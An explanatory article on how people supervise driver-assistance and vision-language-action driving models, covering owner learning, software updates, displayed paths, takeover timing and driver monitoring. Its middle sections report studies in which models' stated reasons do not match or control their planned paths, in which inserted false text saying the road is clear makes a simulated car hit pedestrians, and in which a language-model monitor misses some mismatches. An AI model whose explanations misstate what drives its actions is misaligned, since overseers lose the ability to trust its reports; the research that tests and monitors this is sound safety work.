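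The extra work of supervising is clearest in a merge. A person driving by hand must see the cars coming in and make room for them. A supervisor must also judge whether the system has allowed for them, using only the car's movements and its screen. One participant had to steer away when the "car didn't see the other cars coming in". A military officer who had monitored aircraft systems was "always looking for it to make a mistake", even when it drove well.

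Many participants became better at this with practice. The owner who described the hundred passes usually knew what the car would do. Others had learned which lane markings or junction layouts tended to come before trouble. Several used the system on motorways and long trips but avoided using it on city streets, where one said it "just makes more bad decisions". Knowing roughly where the car is likely to fail is useful because owners can avoid those roads, even without knowing what it would do wrong there.

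Participants also learned from other owners. One pointed out that the system comes with no manual, and several had learned about sudden needless braking or difficult junctions from videos and posts before encountering these problems themselves. Owners can learn this way about failures too rare to discover through their own driving, though people are more likely to post a dramatic failure than an ordinary one.

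Familiarity didn't always keep people alert. The developer who spoke of two sets of drivers also admitted falling asleep for a few seconds on the highway, and another participant said "you could zone out" on long drives.

The researchers had no record of what the cars did, so these interviews can't show how accurate anyone's predictions were. The participants were also enthusiasts. Most came to the study through social media or direct contact, and 15 of the 17 reported usage of 90% or more. Fifteen had used the system for at least two years, so their habits may date partly from the hand-written software that Tesla replaced in 2024.

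Experience may teach owners less about failures than one might expect, because many take over before the car has done anything wrong. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports this behavior in a larger set of interviews, with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and the earlier test version of Full Self-Driving. One user, describing waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic and wondering how the car would accelerate, said "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out". Another said they pressed the brake about 80% of the time because the car brakes later than a person would, though they were "pretty sure it would stop".

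Supervisors should step in early when in doubt, but owners who do so seldom find out what the car would have done in the situations that worry them most. If an owner always brakes first, only another run of the same scene could show whether the car would have stopped late or not at all. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows whether a crash would have followed.

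### When an update changes a car the driver has learned

What an owner learns about the car applies to one version of the software. Training the network to fix one fault changes parameters it also uses in other situations, so the next version may also behave differently at a junction unrelated to the fault.

Owners notice changes from software updates, at least large ones. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) describes a September 2023 Full Self-Driving update that went wrong for one driver. Several others reported similar problems, and there was widespread confusion about what had changed. Some participants in Mukherjee and colleagues' study had seen improvements, including less frequent needless braking, but said they needed time to adjust. One described having to "restart each trust again" after an update. The researchers stopped recruiting partly because, after further updates, participants would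 have been describing different versions of the software.

Some owners test each release. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees drives every new version along the same stretches of road. If it does "something really bad" a few times in one place, this owner stops using it there until the next update. Another sees no point in retesting the same area between updates, because they expect the car to behave much as it did before. Others stop using a bad release altogether until the next one arrives.

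Retesting works well for frequent faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a new version misbehaves on 2% of passes through a junction, the rate described by the owner with the hundred passes, ten test drives have an 82% chance of revealing nothing (0.98¹⁰). A 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once requires about 149 passes. An owner who commutes through the junction twice each working day would need about 15 weeks to make them, and another update could arrive before then.

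An update that improves an AI can make a person and the AI perform worse together. Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which online workers and an AI judged whether boxes were defective. The AI was right 80% of the time. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Always accepting the AI's answer earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could make money only by learning when the AI was wrong, for example on blue squares.

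Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced no new errors (for example, the AI now failed only on small blue squares), the workers' results improved. When it introduced new kinds of errors, they did worse than workers whose AI had not been updated, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. These workers got feedback after every round, from an AI that was still wrong about one time in seven, which is far more feedback than a driver gets.

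Bansal and colleagues propose scoring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means no new errors. When they retrained ordinary prediction models on more data, accuracy rose, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

A good driving policy can score close to 1 even when all its failures occur where the previous version drove correctly. Suppose the old version fails at 10 of 10,000 junctions and the new one fails at 5, none of them among the original 10. The compatibility score is 9,985/9,990, or 0.9995. But every failure is now at a junction where the owner had good reason to relax, and having learned to be ready to brake at the original 10 no longer helps. The share of the new version's failures that are new, here 100%, would be a much better warning.

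Developers could address this by adding a term to the training objective that penalises errors on cases the old version got right, as Bansal and colleagues did. In their tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible without losing much accuracy, while a heavy one could reduce accuracy more. For a car, the penalty might mean that an update fixes fewer faults overall, which would be hard to defend if the faults were dangerous.

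Telling owners what has changed avoids that trade-off. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how developers can replay recorded drives through a new version before release and check its paths for safety and comfort. Developers could use the same replay to list the places where the new version drives most differently from the old one, and the car could warn its owner the first time it approaches each place. This would miss any change that doesn't show up in the recorded drives.

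## What the car shows and says about its plans

Owners would depend less on their memory of past drives if the car displayed what it was about to do. A car can give its supervisor three kinds of information about a plan:

- A drawn path is the policy's own output, plotted on a screen or projected onto the windscreen. It covers the next few seconds.
- Drawn objects are boxes and labels for cars, people and traffic lights. They may come from a separate output that the policy doesn't use when it chooses a path.
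- Stated reasoning is text that gives a reason for the manoeuvre, such as slowing for a red light. It comes from a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model, which can produce text about the scene as well as a path.

The path shows what the car is about to do but not why. Objects and text give the reason only if they affect the path, though they seem to give it either way.

### Drawn paths and objects

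If the screen shows the same path that the car's controller receives, it shows the plan accurately, but the plan can still change. Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA driving model examined in most of the studies below, plans 6.4 seconds ahead (about 89 metres at 50 kilometres an hour) but can replace that plan every tenth of a second. Separate safety software can also override the plan, as the emergency braking did in the CW-Net cyclist tests. A policy that outputs steering and pedal commands directly has no planned path to display.

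Objects drawn on the display are harder to interpret. As with the labels in Wayve's early network, a box around a pedestrian doesn't show that the planned path takes the pedestrian into account. A supervisor can reasonably cover the brake when a box is missing, but should not be much reassured by a correct one.

Swain, Kaye and Rakotonirainy (2023) tested whether a drawn path helps people anticipate silent failures. They showed 394 Australian drivers photographs of traffic scenes with the car's planned path drawn on the road, as a head-up display would project it. Some paths were safe and others led into an unsafe manoeuvre. With the path display, participants correctly judged whether the driver needed to intervene 87% of the time. The experiment also varied whether boxes marked the road users the system had recognised.

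So most people can spot a dangerous plan when they see one drawn. But with a photograph they have time to look, and being asked about it alerts them that something may be wrong. A supervisor on the road has to look at the right moment without a prompt, after months in which nearly every path was fine. The 87% score also doesn't separate missed dangers from false alarms. If drivers misjudged 13% of safe paths in traffic, they would intervene needlessly in about one in eight scenes.

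A drawn path could still save the supervisor time with the pedestrian thirty metres ahead. If the path continues past the crossing point, the supervisor can see the error before the car has failed to slow down, so they don't need to know how early this car normally brakes. But the policy may draw such a path for a few tenths of a second before it reacts to the pedestrian, and the supervisor would have to learn how long to wait. The path also shows where the car will go but not when, and a path through the crossing point may be safe if the pedestrian is walking briskly.

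### How a driving model produces its reasons

Alpamayo 1.5 first generates one sentence about what to do and why. A separate component then generates the path, using the camera images and that sentence. AutoVLA, another VLA model, generates a longer explanation and then continues the same sequence with symbols that stand for short movements of the car. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. It then compresses the result into a list of numbers that guides its path planner.

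In all three models, the text comes before the path and can influence it, but the images can also influence the path directly. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, warns that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. CW-Net's design rules this out for its concept values.

A driver who reads that the car is slowing for a red light might want to know three things:

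1. Is the light really red?
2. Does the planned path slow down?
3. Did the reason in the text produce the slowing?

Only the third question concerns faithfulness. A car might slow because the vehicle in front is slowing, while its text correctly mentions a red light that had no effect on the path. The text would be true and match the action, but it would mislead the driver about what the car will do at the next red light with no vehicle in front.

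### Changing the words and keeping the scene

The most direct way to test the third question is to edit the text, keep the camera images the same and generate the path again. At KAIST, a South Korean university, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). In one example, they changed a sentence about nudging left around a truck on the right into one about nudging right around a truck on the left.

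Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, even when the meaning stays the same. The team therefore also paraphrased each explanation and subtracted the paraphrase's effect:

Effect of an edit = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after a paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. To judge whether an effect was large, the team also blanked the camera images, which moved the path by an average of 2.4 to 3.3 metres, depending on the model and the dataset. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of that distance. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded drives.

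| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% | −1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 18% | 19% |

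AutoVLA and ORION need some text in the usual place, but its content matters much less. Alpamayo 1.5 is the opposite. Changing the decision in its text moves its path by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, but deleting the text has barely more effect than paraphrasing it. A plausible explanation is that the model's own sentence usually agrees with what the images already suggest, so the text matters only when someone inserts a sentence that disagrees. If so, the text can influence the car but seldom determines what it does in ordinary driving.

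Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling between text and action as weak, though it looks less negligible in metres. The wrong decision in the text moved the last point of Alpamayo 1.5's path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. A shift of two metres along the road might only delay the car by a moment, while the same shift sideways could put it halfway into the next lane. The distance measure doesn't distinguish between these cases or show whether the path moved in the direction the edited text called for.

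### Do the words have the effect they describe?

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) measured which way changing the model's text shifts its planned path. The team ran Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty road in the CARLA simulator and replaced its text with a sentence about a pedestrian or a car ahead. The position the model planned to reach in two seconds moved back by 0.35 metres for the pedestrian and 0.39 metres for the car. A sentence about accelerating moved it forward by 0.08 metres. When the team put the model's own text back in by the same procedure, the path didn't change, so the procedure wasn't causing the shifts.

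Small changes add up when the same false sentence appears at every step. After 5.9 seconds with the sentence about a car ahead, the simulated vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than normal.

The team then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted false text saying that the road was clear. The car always stopped without the false text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override what the cameras show when the obstacle doesn't stand out visually.

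ORION's text also affected its path, but not through its meaning. An explanation that the model had produced while braking shortened the planned path by an average of 0.437 metres when the team inserted it elsewhere. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, by 0.846 metres. Yet in most of the scenarios, ORION's stated decisions to speed up or slow down matched its actions more often than Alpamayo 1.5's did. They matched because ORION's text and path both responded to the same images. A driver who checked ORION's statements against its driving would therefore come to trust them, even though their meaning didn't control the path.

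### Why one study calls the text decorative

In *CausalDriveBench*, by contrast, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) concluded that Alpamayo 1.5's text is "functionally decorative". They took a scene in which the car was accelerating through a green light and replaced the model's text with five incompatible explanations, including an emergency stop, a left turn and a right turn. The path stayed the same each time.

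This verdict rests on a single scene. The KAIST team used 349 recorded driving events in the format Alpamayo's developers intended, and its result is an average that could easily include many scenes where the text had no effect. A green light and an open junction are also strong visual evidence, which Nguyen and colleagues found can outweigh the text.

That explanation is incomplete. Chembu and colleagues also hid the camera images and the car's recent motion from the model, which should have given the text more influence, but the path still didn't respond to it. The result would have been the same if the replacement text had never reached the part of the model that generates the path. In the other two studies, the text must have reached that part, because Alpamayo 1.5's path moved when the text's meaning changed. Running all three procedures on the same scenes would show whether the scene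 or the procedure accounts for the difference.

*VLADriveBench* probably overstates the effect in the other direction. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 on real images, and CARLA's artificial ones probably weaken the model's vision and give the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as an upper limit. On one empty suburban road, the unaltered model failed to finish in all four trials because it kept getting stuck after producing text about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the team inserted text about accelerating, it finished every time.

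Current evidence suggests that the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text affects its path, modestly on real images and more strongly when the images are unfamiliar or the obstacle is hard to see. The KAIST and Uber results both suggest that the earlier Alpamayo-R1 responds less to the meaning of its text. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's reinforcement learning, but they note that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the cause isn't certain.

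The main part of *CausalDriveBench* has 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car and what would happen if they changed. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and accuracy in planning a path. Good answers are therefore a poor guide to how well a model drives, but comparing models doesn't show whether the text influences the path within any one of them.

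### Removing an object from the picture

Editing the text shows whether it can affect the planned path. Manalu and colleagues tested whether the text depends on the scene by erasing the object named in a model's explanation from the image and running the model again. They used image-editing software that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded edits that left visible traces. For Alpamayo 1.5, they made edited images for 157 objects.

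None of the three models tested this way produced text that still mentioned the missing object. This is encouraging because it means the models weren't just repeating familiar phrases regardless of the images. But the path didn't always change to match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first gave a stopped truck as its reason for nudging right. With the edited images, its text described nudging left for a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

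### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path ended on the same side as its unedited text indicated, whenever that text committed it to moving left or right. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes on PhysicalAI-AV, slightly worse than chance.

The method has a likely flaw, because the team judged the side from the path's sideways endpoint and describes no correction for bends in the road. In an example from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), Alpamayo 1.5 produced text about nudging left to avoid a rubbish bin, and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of a straight line drawn ahead from the car. But the lane curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car did move left, as the text stated, from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left.

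Even a gentle bend can hide a nudge in this way. On a bend of radius R, a car that only follows its lane for a distance s ends up about s²/2R to one side of its original heading. At 10 metres a second it covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, so a bend with a radius of 300 metres moves it 6.8 metres sideways, while a nudge around a bin may move it only 1.5 metres. If left and right bends are equally common and unrelated to the nudges, the endpoint will match the text about half the time.

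If AutoVLA's text mostly concerned turns at junctions, bends would affect its score much less. The typical endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM were 7.06 metres apart, against 0.01 metres for Alpamayo 1.5, which fits this explanation. AutoVLA also matched its text in 66 of 74 scenes on PhysicalAI-AV, so the dataset alone doesn't explain the gap. But these may not be the same scenes as Alpamayo's 155, because each model gives a definite direction in different places.

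Some of Alpamayo 1.5's mismatches are surely real, since people who checked its paths against the lanes found others. No one will know how many of the 84 are real until someone measures them relative to the lane.

### Checking the text against the path

Yu and colleagues examined 150 pairs of explanations and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. They first checked whether each explanation was reliable, meaning that it was true of the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a reason that supported the manoeuvre. One hundred passed, and 43 of the 50 that failed contained a claim that the images didn't support, such as that a vehicle in the next lane was "ahead in our lane".

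Explanations for following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but explanations for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. A supervisor might particularly want an explanation for a lane change.

The researchers then compared the 100 reliable explanations with the planned paths, and 26 didn't match. So 74 of the original 150 explanations, just under half, were both reliable and consistent with the planned path. The sample was chosen to cover a wide variety of scenes and manoeuvres, so the proportion in everyday driving may be higher.

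Seven of the 26 paths that didn't match the car's text were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that did (3%). The sample is small, and one person labelled most of the pairs. Still, the result suggests that the text could be useful even if it isn't a faithful explanation. Software can check whether the text and path disagree, which would mean that at least one of them is wrong.

The team built a runtime monitor to do this. It works in four steps:

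1. It obtains the nearby lanes from a detailed map.
2. It finds the route through those lanes that the planned path follows most closely, by minimising the sum of the squared distances between them.
3. It calculates how far the path lies to the left or right of that route at each point.
4. It gives these distances, the car's planned speeds and the text to a language model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

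With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs. Without the lane information, the same judge caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15. Some errors remained because the monitor had no information about other vehicles. For example, when the text was about keeping a distance from the car ahead, some judges treated mild acceleration as a contradiction without any data on the size of the gap.

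The monitor works less well as a safety alarm. With the same judge, it flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths among the 100 pairs, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. If that rate held on the road, at ten plans a second, it would flag about two safe plans every second. Many of these alarms would be for real mismatches that weren't dangerous. In a test with another judge, requiring two flagged plans in a row raised the share of alarms that were real mismatches from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

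Speed is another obstacle. One hosted language model typically took 3.75 seconds to judge a pair, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 52 metres. A small model on a local processor took about 30 seconds. A specialised model that outputs only probabilities took a tenth of a second, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs.

A consistency monitor also can't detect a dangerous path that matches its text. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five matched their text. Monitors that check the path for collisions, instead of comparing it with the text, could catch some of these. The lane-aware monitor as designed needs a detailed map, which not every car has.

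### Training a model to mean what it says

Developers can also try to make the text and the path agree during training, as Alpamayo's developers did by rewarding agreement during reinforcement learning. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a 2026 study from Stanford, NVIDIA and other institutions, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues first examined whether such training also improves the text. They compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

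They then trained a separate model, called Pinocchio, to judge five links in a structured explanation:

- between the camera image and the description of the scene
- between that description and the reason for a manoeuvre
- between the reason and the named manoeuvre
- between the named manoeuvre and the path
- directly between the reason and the path

During reinforcement learning, the driving model received a higher reward when its path was closer to a human driver's and when Pinocchio judged the links to be consistent. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for its path. The model's average distance from the human driver's path was slightly larger, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17 for the path-only model.

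These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and judged the final results. In a check on 100 explanations, Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on 87% to 95% of the cases they rated, depending on the link. Gemini is a reasonable judge, but the driving model may still have learned some patterns specific to Gemini's judgments.

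Consistency also doesn't prove faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues show that if the path really depends on each step of the explanation, all the links must be consistent. The reverse doesn't follow, because a model can compute its path from the images by another route and produce text that agrees with it. ORION shows that this can happen. To test whether the new training made the text more faithful, researchers would have to edit the trained model's text and see whether the path changes to match.

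The team tested how its models respond to changes in the scene by using Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 images. The model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in both its text and its path in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), against 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. This difference is too small to establish an improvement. Both models failed in more than 90% of cases, although neither had been trained on artificially edited images.

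Rewarding a model when its explanations agree with its driving may have drawbacks. On *CausalDriveBench*'s questions, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 37%, while a general-purpose model from the family it was built on scored 71%. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward lowered Alpamayo's score by discouraging explanations that don't fit the model's usual driving. This is only a hypothesis, because their evidence is a comparison of three models that were trained differently.

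A more basic difficulty is that a faithful explanation, one that controls the car's path, can still be false. In the Uber team's simulations, false text about a clear road sent the car into a pedestrian. Such errors do less harm when the text doesn't control the path, but then the text can't explain what the car does. A developer who strengthens the link between text and path therefore also needs to make the text more accurate. In *Drive the Thoughts*, a third of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations were unreliable.

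### What a driver could use at speed

The sentence about nudging left for the rubbish bin has 11 words, so it takes nearly three seconds to read at a typical speed of four words a second. In the pedestrian example, braking must begin within 1.2 seconds. Reading also takes the driver's eyes off the road. The car could speak the sentence instead, but that would be no faster.

Generating the text takes time too. Tang and colleagues cite a planner that needed 6.58 seconds with written reasoning and 4.46 seconds with a compressed version, which also drove slightly better. They also describe systems that learn from written explanations during training but don't write any while driving. Training on explanations might make such a system drive better, but it would have none to show the driver.

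At speed, then, the drawn path is the most useful of the three. A driver can see at a glance that it leads into the wrong lane, and can steer away without knowing why. A missing box can show the driver where to look. Text would have to be cut to a word or a symbol for the next manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and appear early enough for the driver to check the mirror and reject the manoeuvre.

Full sentences make more sense when the driver has time to read them, for example after an unexplained stop or at the end of a trip. Even then, the stated reason is only a clue to why the car acted as it did. If the text gives a parked van as the reason for a stop, the owner can check whether the car stops there again when the van is gone.

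## Overriding the car: authority, warning and time

A driver who sees from the drawn path that the car is heading into the wrong lane still has to change where it goes. Three things must be true for that to work:

- The driver has authority, meaning that the car follows the driver's input whenever it conflicts with the policy's.
- The driver has the ability to act. They are watching the road, they understand that something is wrong, and their hands and feet are ready to respond.
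- The driver has time. The input comes early enough to change the car's speed or direction before a collision.

Manufacturers can build in the authority to override the car, but having the ability and time to do so depends on the driver and the situation. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page in the Model S owner's manual, drivers can override the system "at any time". The Tesla owner who admitted falling asleep for a few seconds on the highway had full authority over the car but couldn't use it while asleep. A driver who understands the danger half a second too late is able to override the system, but not in time.

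### What each control does

Tesla drivers can intervene in several ways, and only some of them end the system's control:

| Input | Effect | Ends the system's control? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Slows the car | Yes |
| Steering wheel | The driver steers | Yes |
| Right scroll button on the wheel | Switches the system off | Yes |
| Light press on the accelerator | Helps the car along, for example when it hesitates at a stop sign | No |
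| Turn signal | Requests a lane change or a turn; cancelling the signal cancels the manoeuvre | No |

Pressing the brake gives the driver control of the steering as well as the speed, so someone who brakes mid-bend because the car is going too fast must be ready to steer immediately. A light press on the accelerator leaves the system on, and it keeps steering even if the driver assumes they have taken over.

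These rules differ between cars. Pressing the accelerator, for example, switches some systems off but only temporarily overrides others. Tesla recommends that owners practise disengaging the system in a safe place without other road users, which seems like good advice for anyone who changes cars.

Recordings from real roads suggest that cars usually give up control quickly. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. In about a third of the clips, the car was running openpilot, driver-assistance software that people can add to their own vehicles. In the rest, the factory Level 2 system was in control and the openpilot equipment only recorded.

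They then selected 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. This left out drivers who wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver's action began before the system switched off. The median delay was 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about two metres.

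The collection includes only clips in which the system switched off, so we can't use the figures to tell how often a car failed to respond to its driver at all. In the recorded takeovers, the delay in handing over control was tiny compared with the time people need to notice a problem.

### How much time a supervisor has

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour (27.8 metres a second) towards a stopped car. A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a.

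1. A comfortable stop at 3 m/s² takes 129 metres, so a policy that has registered the stopped car would normally start braking at that distance.
2. A hard stop by the driver at 8 m/s² takes 48 metres.
3. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers another 42 metres before the brakes come on. The driver must therefore perceive the need to brake while still 90 metres away.

The car travels the 39 metres between those two points in 1.4 seconds, which is how long the driver has to realise that the car isn't braking.

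A failure to brake is hard to see at first. One second after a car starts braking at 129 metres, it is only 1.5 metres behind where it would have been without braking, and 11 kilometres an hour slower. The driver can feel braking at 3 m/s², so the earliest clue that the car has failed to brake is probably the absence of that feeling.

More generally, if the car normally brakes at a, the driver can brake at b and the driver's reaction time is r, then:

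Time to notice = (v/2) × (1/a − 1/b) − r

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | Car would start braking at | Driver must see the need at | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h, as above | 129 m | 90 m | 1.4 s |
| Wet road, where the driver can brake at only 5 m/s² | 129 m | 119 m | 0.4 s |
| A car that normally brakes later, at 4 m/s² | 96 m | 90 m | 0.2 s |
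| 50 km/h on a dry road | 32 m | 33 m | None |

A car that normally brakes early and gently gives its driver more time to notice when it fails to brake. At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake will react too late, unless their foot is already over the pedal. Cutting the reaction time to 0.8 seconds would give them about 0.6 seconds to notice that the car isn't braking. A pedestrian thirty metres ahead is a harder case, because a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can't stop in time even if they start reacting at once.

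Small delays greatly increase the speed of impact. In the first example, a driver who notices the need to act half a second after the deadline hits the stopped car at about 54 kilometres an hour. With a delay of a full second, the speed is about 76. The driver may still be able to steer around the car, but only if there is room.

The calculation also assumes that the driver knows where the car would normally start to brake. Tesla warns owners never to "make assumptions and predict" when the system will stop at a junction, because its behaviour may appear inconsistent. A driver who takes this seriously can't treat a missing slowdown as a sign that something is wrong, and has to brake whenever in doubt. Many of the Tesla users Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed did this. This is safer, but the driver then does much of the braking in the situations where an automated system would be most useful.

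### Warnings depend on what the car detects

A warning could give the driver more time. When Tesla's system can't steer, it sounds a chime and displays a message to take over immediately. But if the policy hasn't detected a stopped car, that car won't trigger the chime.

*Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that a federal investigation of Tesla's system began with crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. Drivers can't see far in fog either, so a late warning leaves them little time to look for the danger.

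Drivers need time to take back control, even after a timely warning. Wang and Zhou cite research in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over after a non-urgent request. People respond faster in an emergency, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 53 metres in just 1.9 seconds.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Victor and colleagues reported in 2018 that many drivers crashed into an obstacle they were looking at. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used videos of the same 76 people to time what each of them did.

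The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a test track near Gothenburg. A safety driver in the back seat imitated the automation, a method researchers call Wizard of Oz. For 30 minutes the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 kilometres an hour. Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane, revealing either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag about 60 metres ahead, roughly three seconds away. The participants' car neither braked nor warned them.

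The researchers had told all participants beforehand that the system had limits, such as with objects in the lane, and that they could steer or brake at any time. They also sent reminders to anyone who looked away for too long or too often. Even so, 21 of the 76 participants crashed.

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Yet none of the 21 drivers who crashed used the brakes. About a third of those 21 never put their hands on the wheel, and almost half never started to steer.

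The drivers could also have seen the obstacle earlier, from the top of a rise about 11 seconds before they reached it. In the larger of the two experiments, the typical driver visibly reacted about 7.5 seconds before the obstacle but began to steer only about 1.5 seconds before it. The vehicle in front hid the obstacle for some of that time, but many drivers had evidently noticed something long before they acted.

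The most likely reason is what the drivers expected the car to do. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

Drivers' answers about trust are consistent with this. After the drive, 46 people reported that they had highly trusted the automation to handle the obstacle, and all 21 crashes were in this group. High-trust drivers also started steering later, at a median of 1.1 seconds before the obstacle compared with 1.9 for low-trust drivers. However, people who had just crashed may have reported high trust to explain their own inaction.

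Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, by contrast, found that trust in adaptive cruise control did not affect drivers' reactions. But the Gothenburg question was about whether drivers trusted the car to deal with a particular obstacle, which is close to asking what they expected it to do. A driver can trust a car in general and still expect it to fail to deal with a rubbish bag.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to (26%), and the hands-on group started steering no earlier. These groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that having hands on the wheel might help with other failures, such as the car suddenly steering the wrong way, which a driver may resist by reflex.

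### What driver monitoring can detect

Tesla's system uses a cabin camera to check whether the driver is paying attention. It warns drivers who repeatedly look away from the road, and if the camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly, it prompts the driver to push the wheel slightly. A driver who ignores several warnings receives a "strikeout" and can't use the system for the rest of the trip. If the driver still doesn't take the wheel, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Tesla suspends the system for a week after five strikeouts, but removes one strikeout after three and a half days without another.

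These checks can detect a driver who is reading a phone or asleep. They would have warned almost none of the Gothenburg drivers in the last two seconds, because those drivers were already looking at the road.

Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, divides a driver's readiness into several parts that develop at different speeds. A person can look at the road without understanding what is happening there, or intend to step in without being able to handle the car. In her example, a car asks its driver to stop watching a film because of roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and answers "I'm ready", but the glance may show understanding or just compliance. Feng is writing about cars that let the driver do other things until asked to take over. The distinction matters even more in supervised driving, where the driver may have to act without being asked.

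A camera may be more useful for measuring attention over a whole drive. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of what the Gothenburg drivers did during the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked too little at the road ahead, stared at the middle of it, or responded slowly to reminders. Among those who crashed, 70% had looked too little at the road ahead. A car that detected these habits could keep a longer gap to the vehicle in front or end the automation on a quiet stretch of road.

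Even a long record of where someone looked doesn't reveal what they expect the car to do. The car could find out by asking the driver, for example, which lane is closed ahead. But Feng notes that such a question can take up attention the driver needs for the manoeuvre.

### After the driver steps in

The driver is still in danger after touching the brake. Wang and Zhou measured this danger by time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the example at 100 kilometres an hour, a driver 90 metres from the stopped car has a time-to-collision of 3.2 seconds.

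In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. Where drivers braked, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. It typically took 2.1 seconds for the gap to stop closing or time-to-collision to return to its earlier level, but in about a quarter of cases it took more than five seconds.

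That sounds alarming, but time-to-collision also falls during a well-judged stop. Wang and Zhou give its rate of change as:

−1 + s × b/c²

Here s is the gap, c is the closing speed and b is how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead. A driver who brakes just hard enough to avoid a collision has b = c²/2s. Putting this into the formula gives −½, so time-to-collision falls by half a second every second until the gap stops closing. It rises only if the driver brakes more than twice as hard as necessary. The 78.5% therefore doesn't measure how many takeovers came too late.

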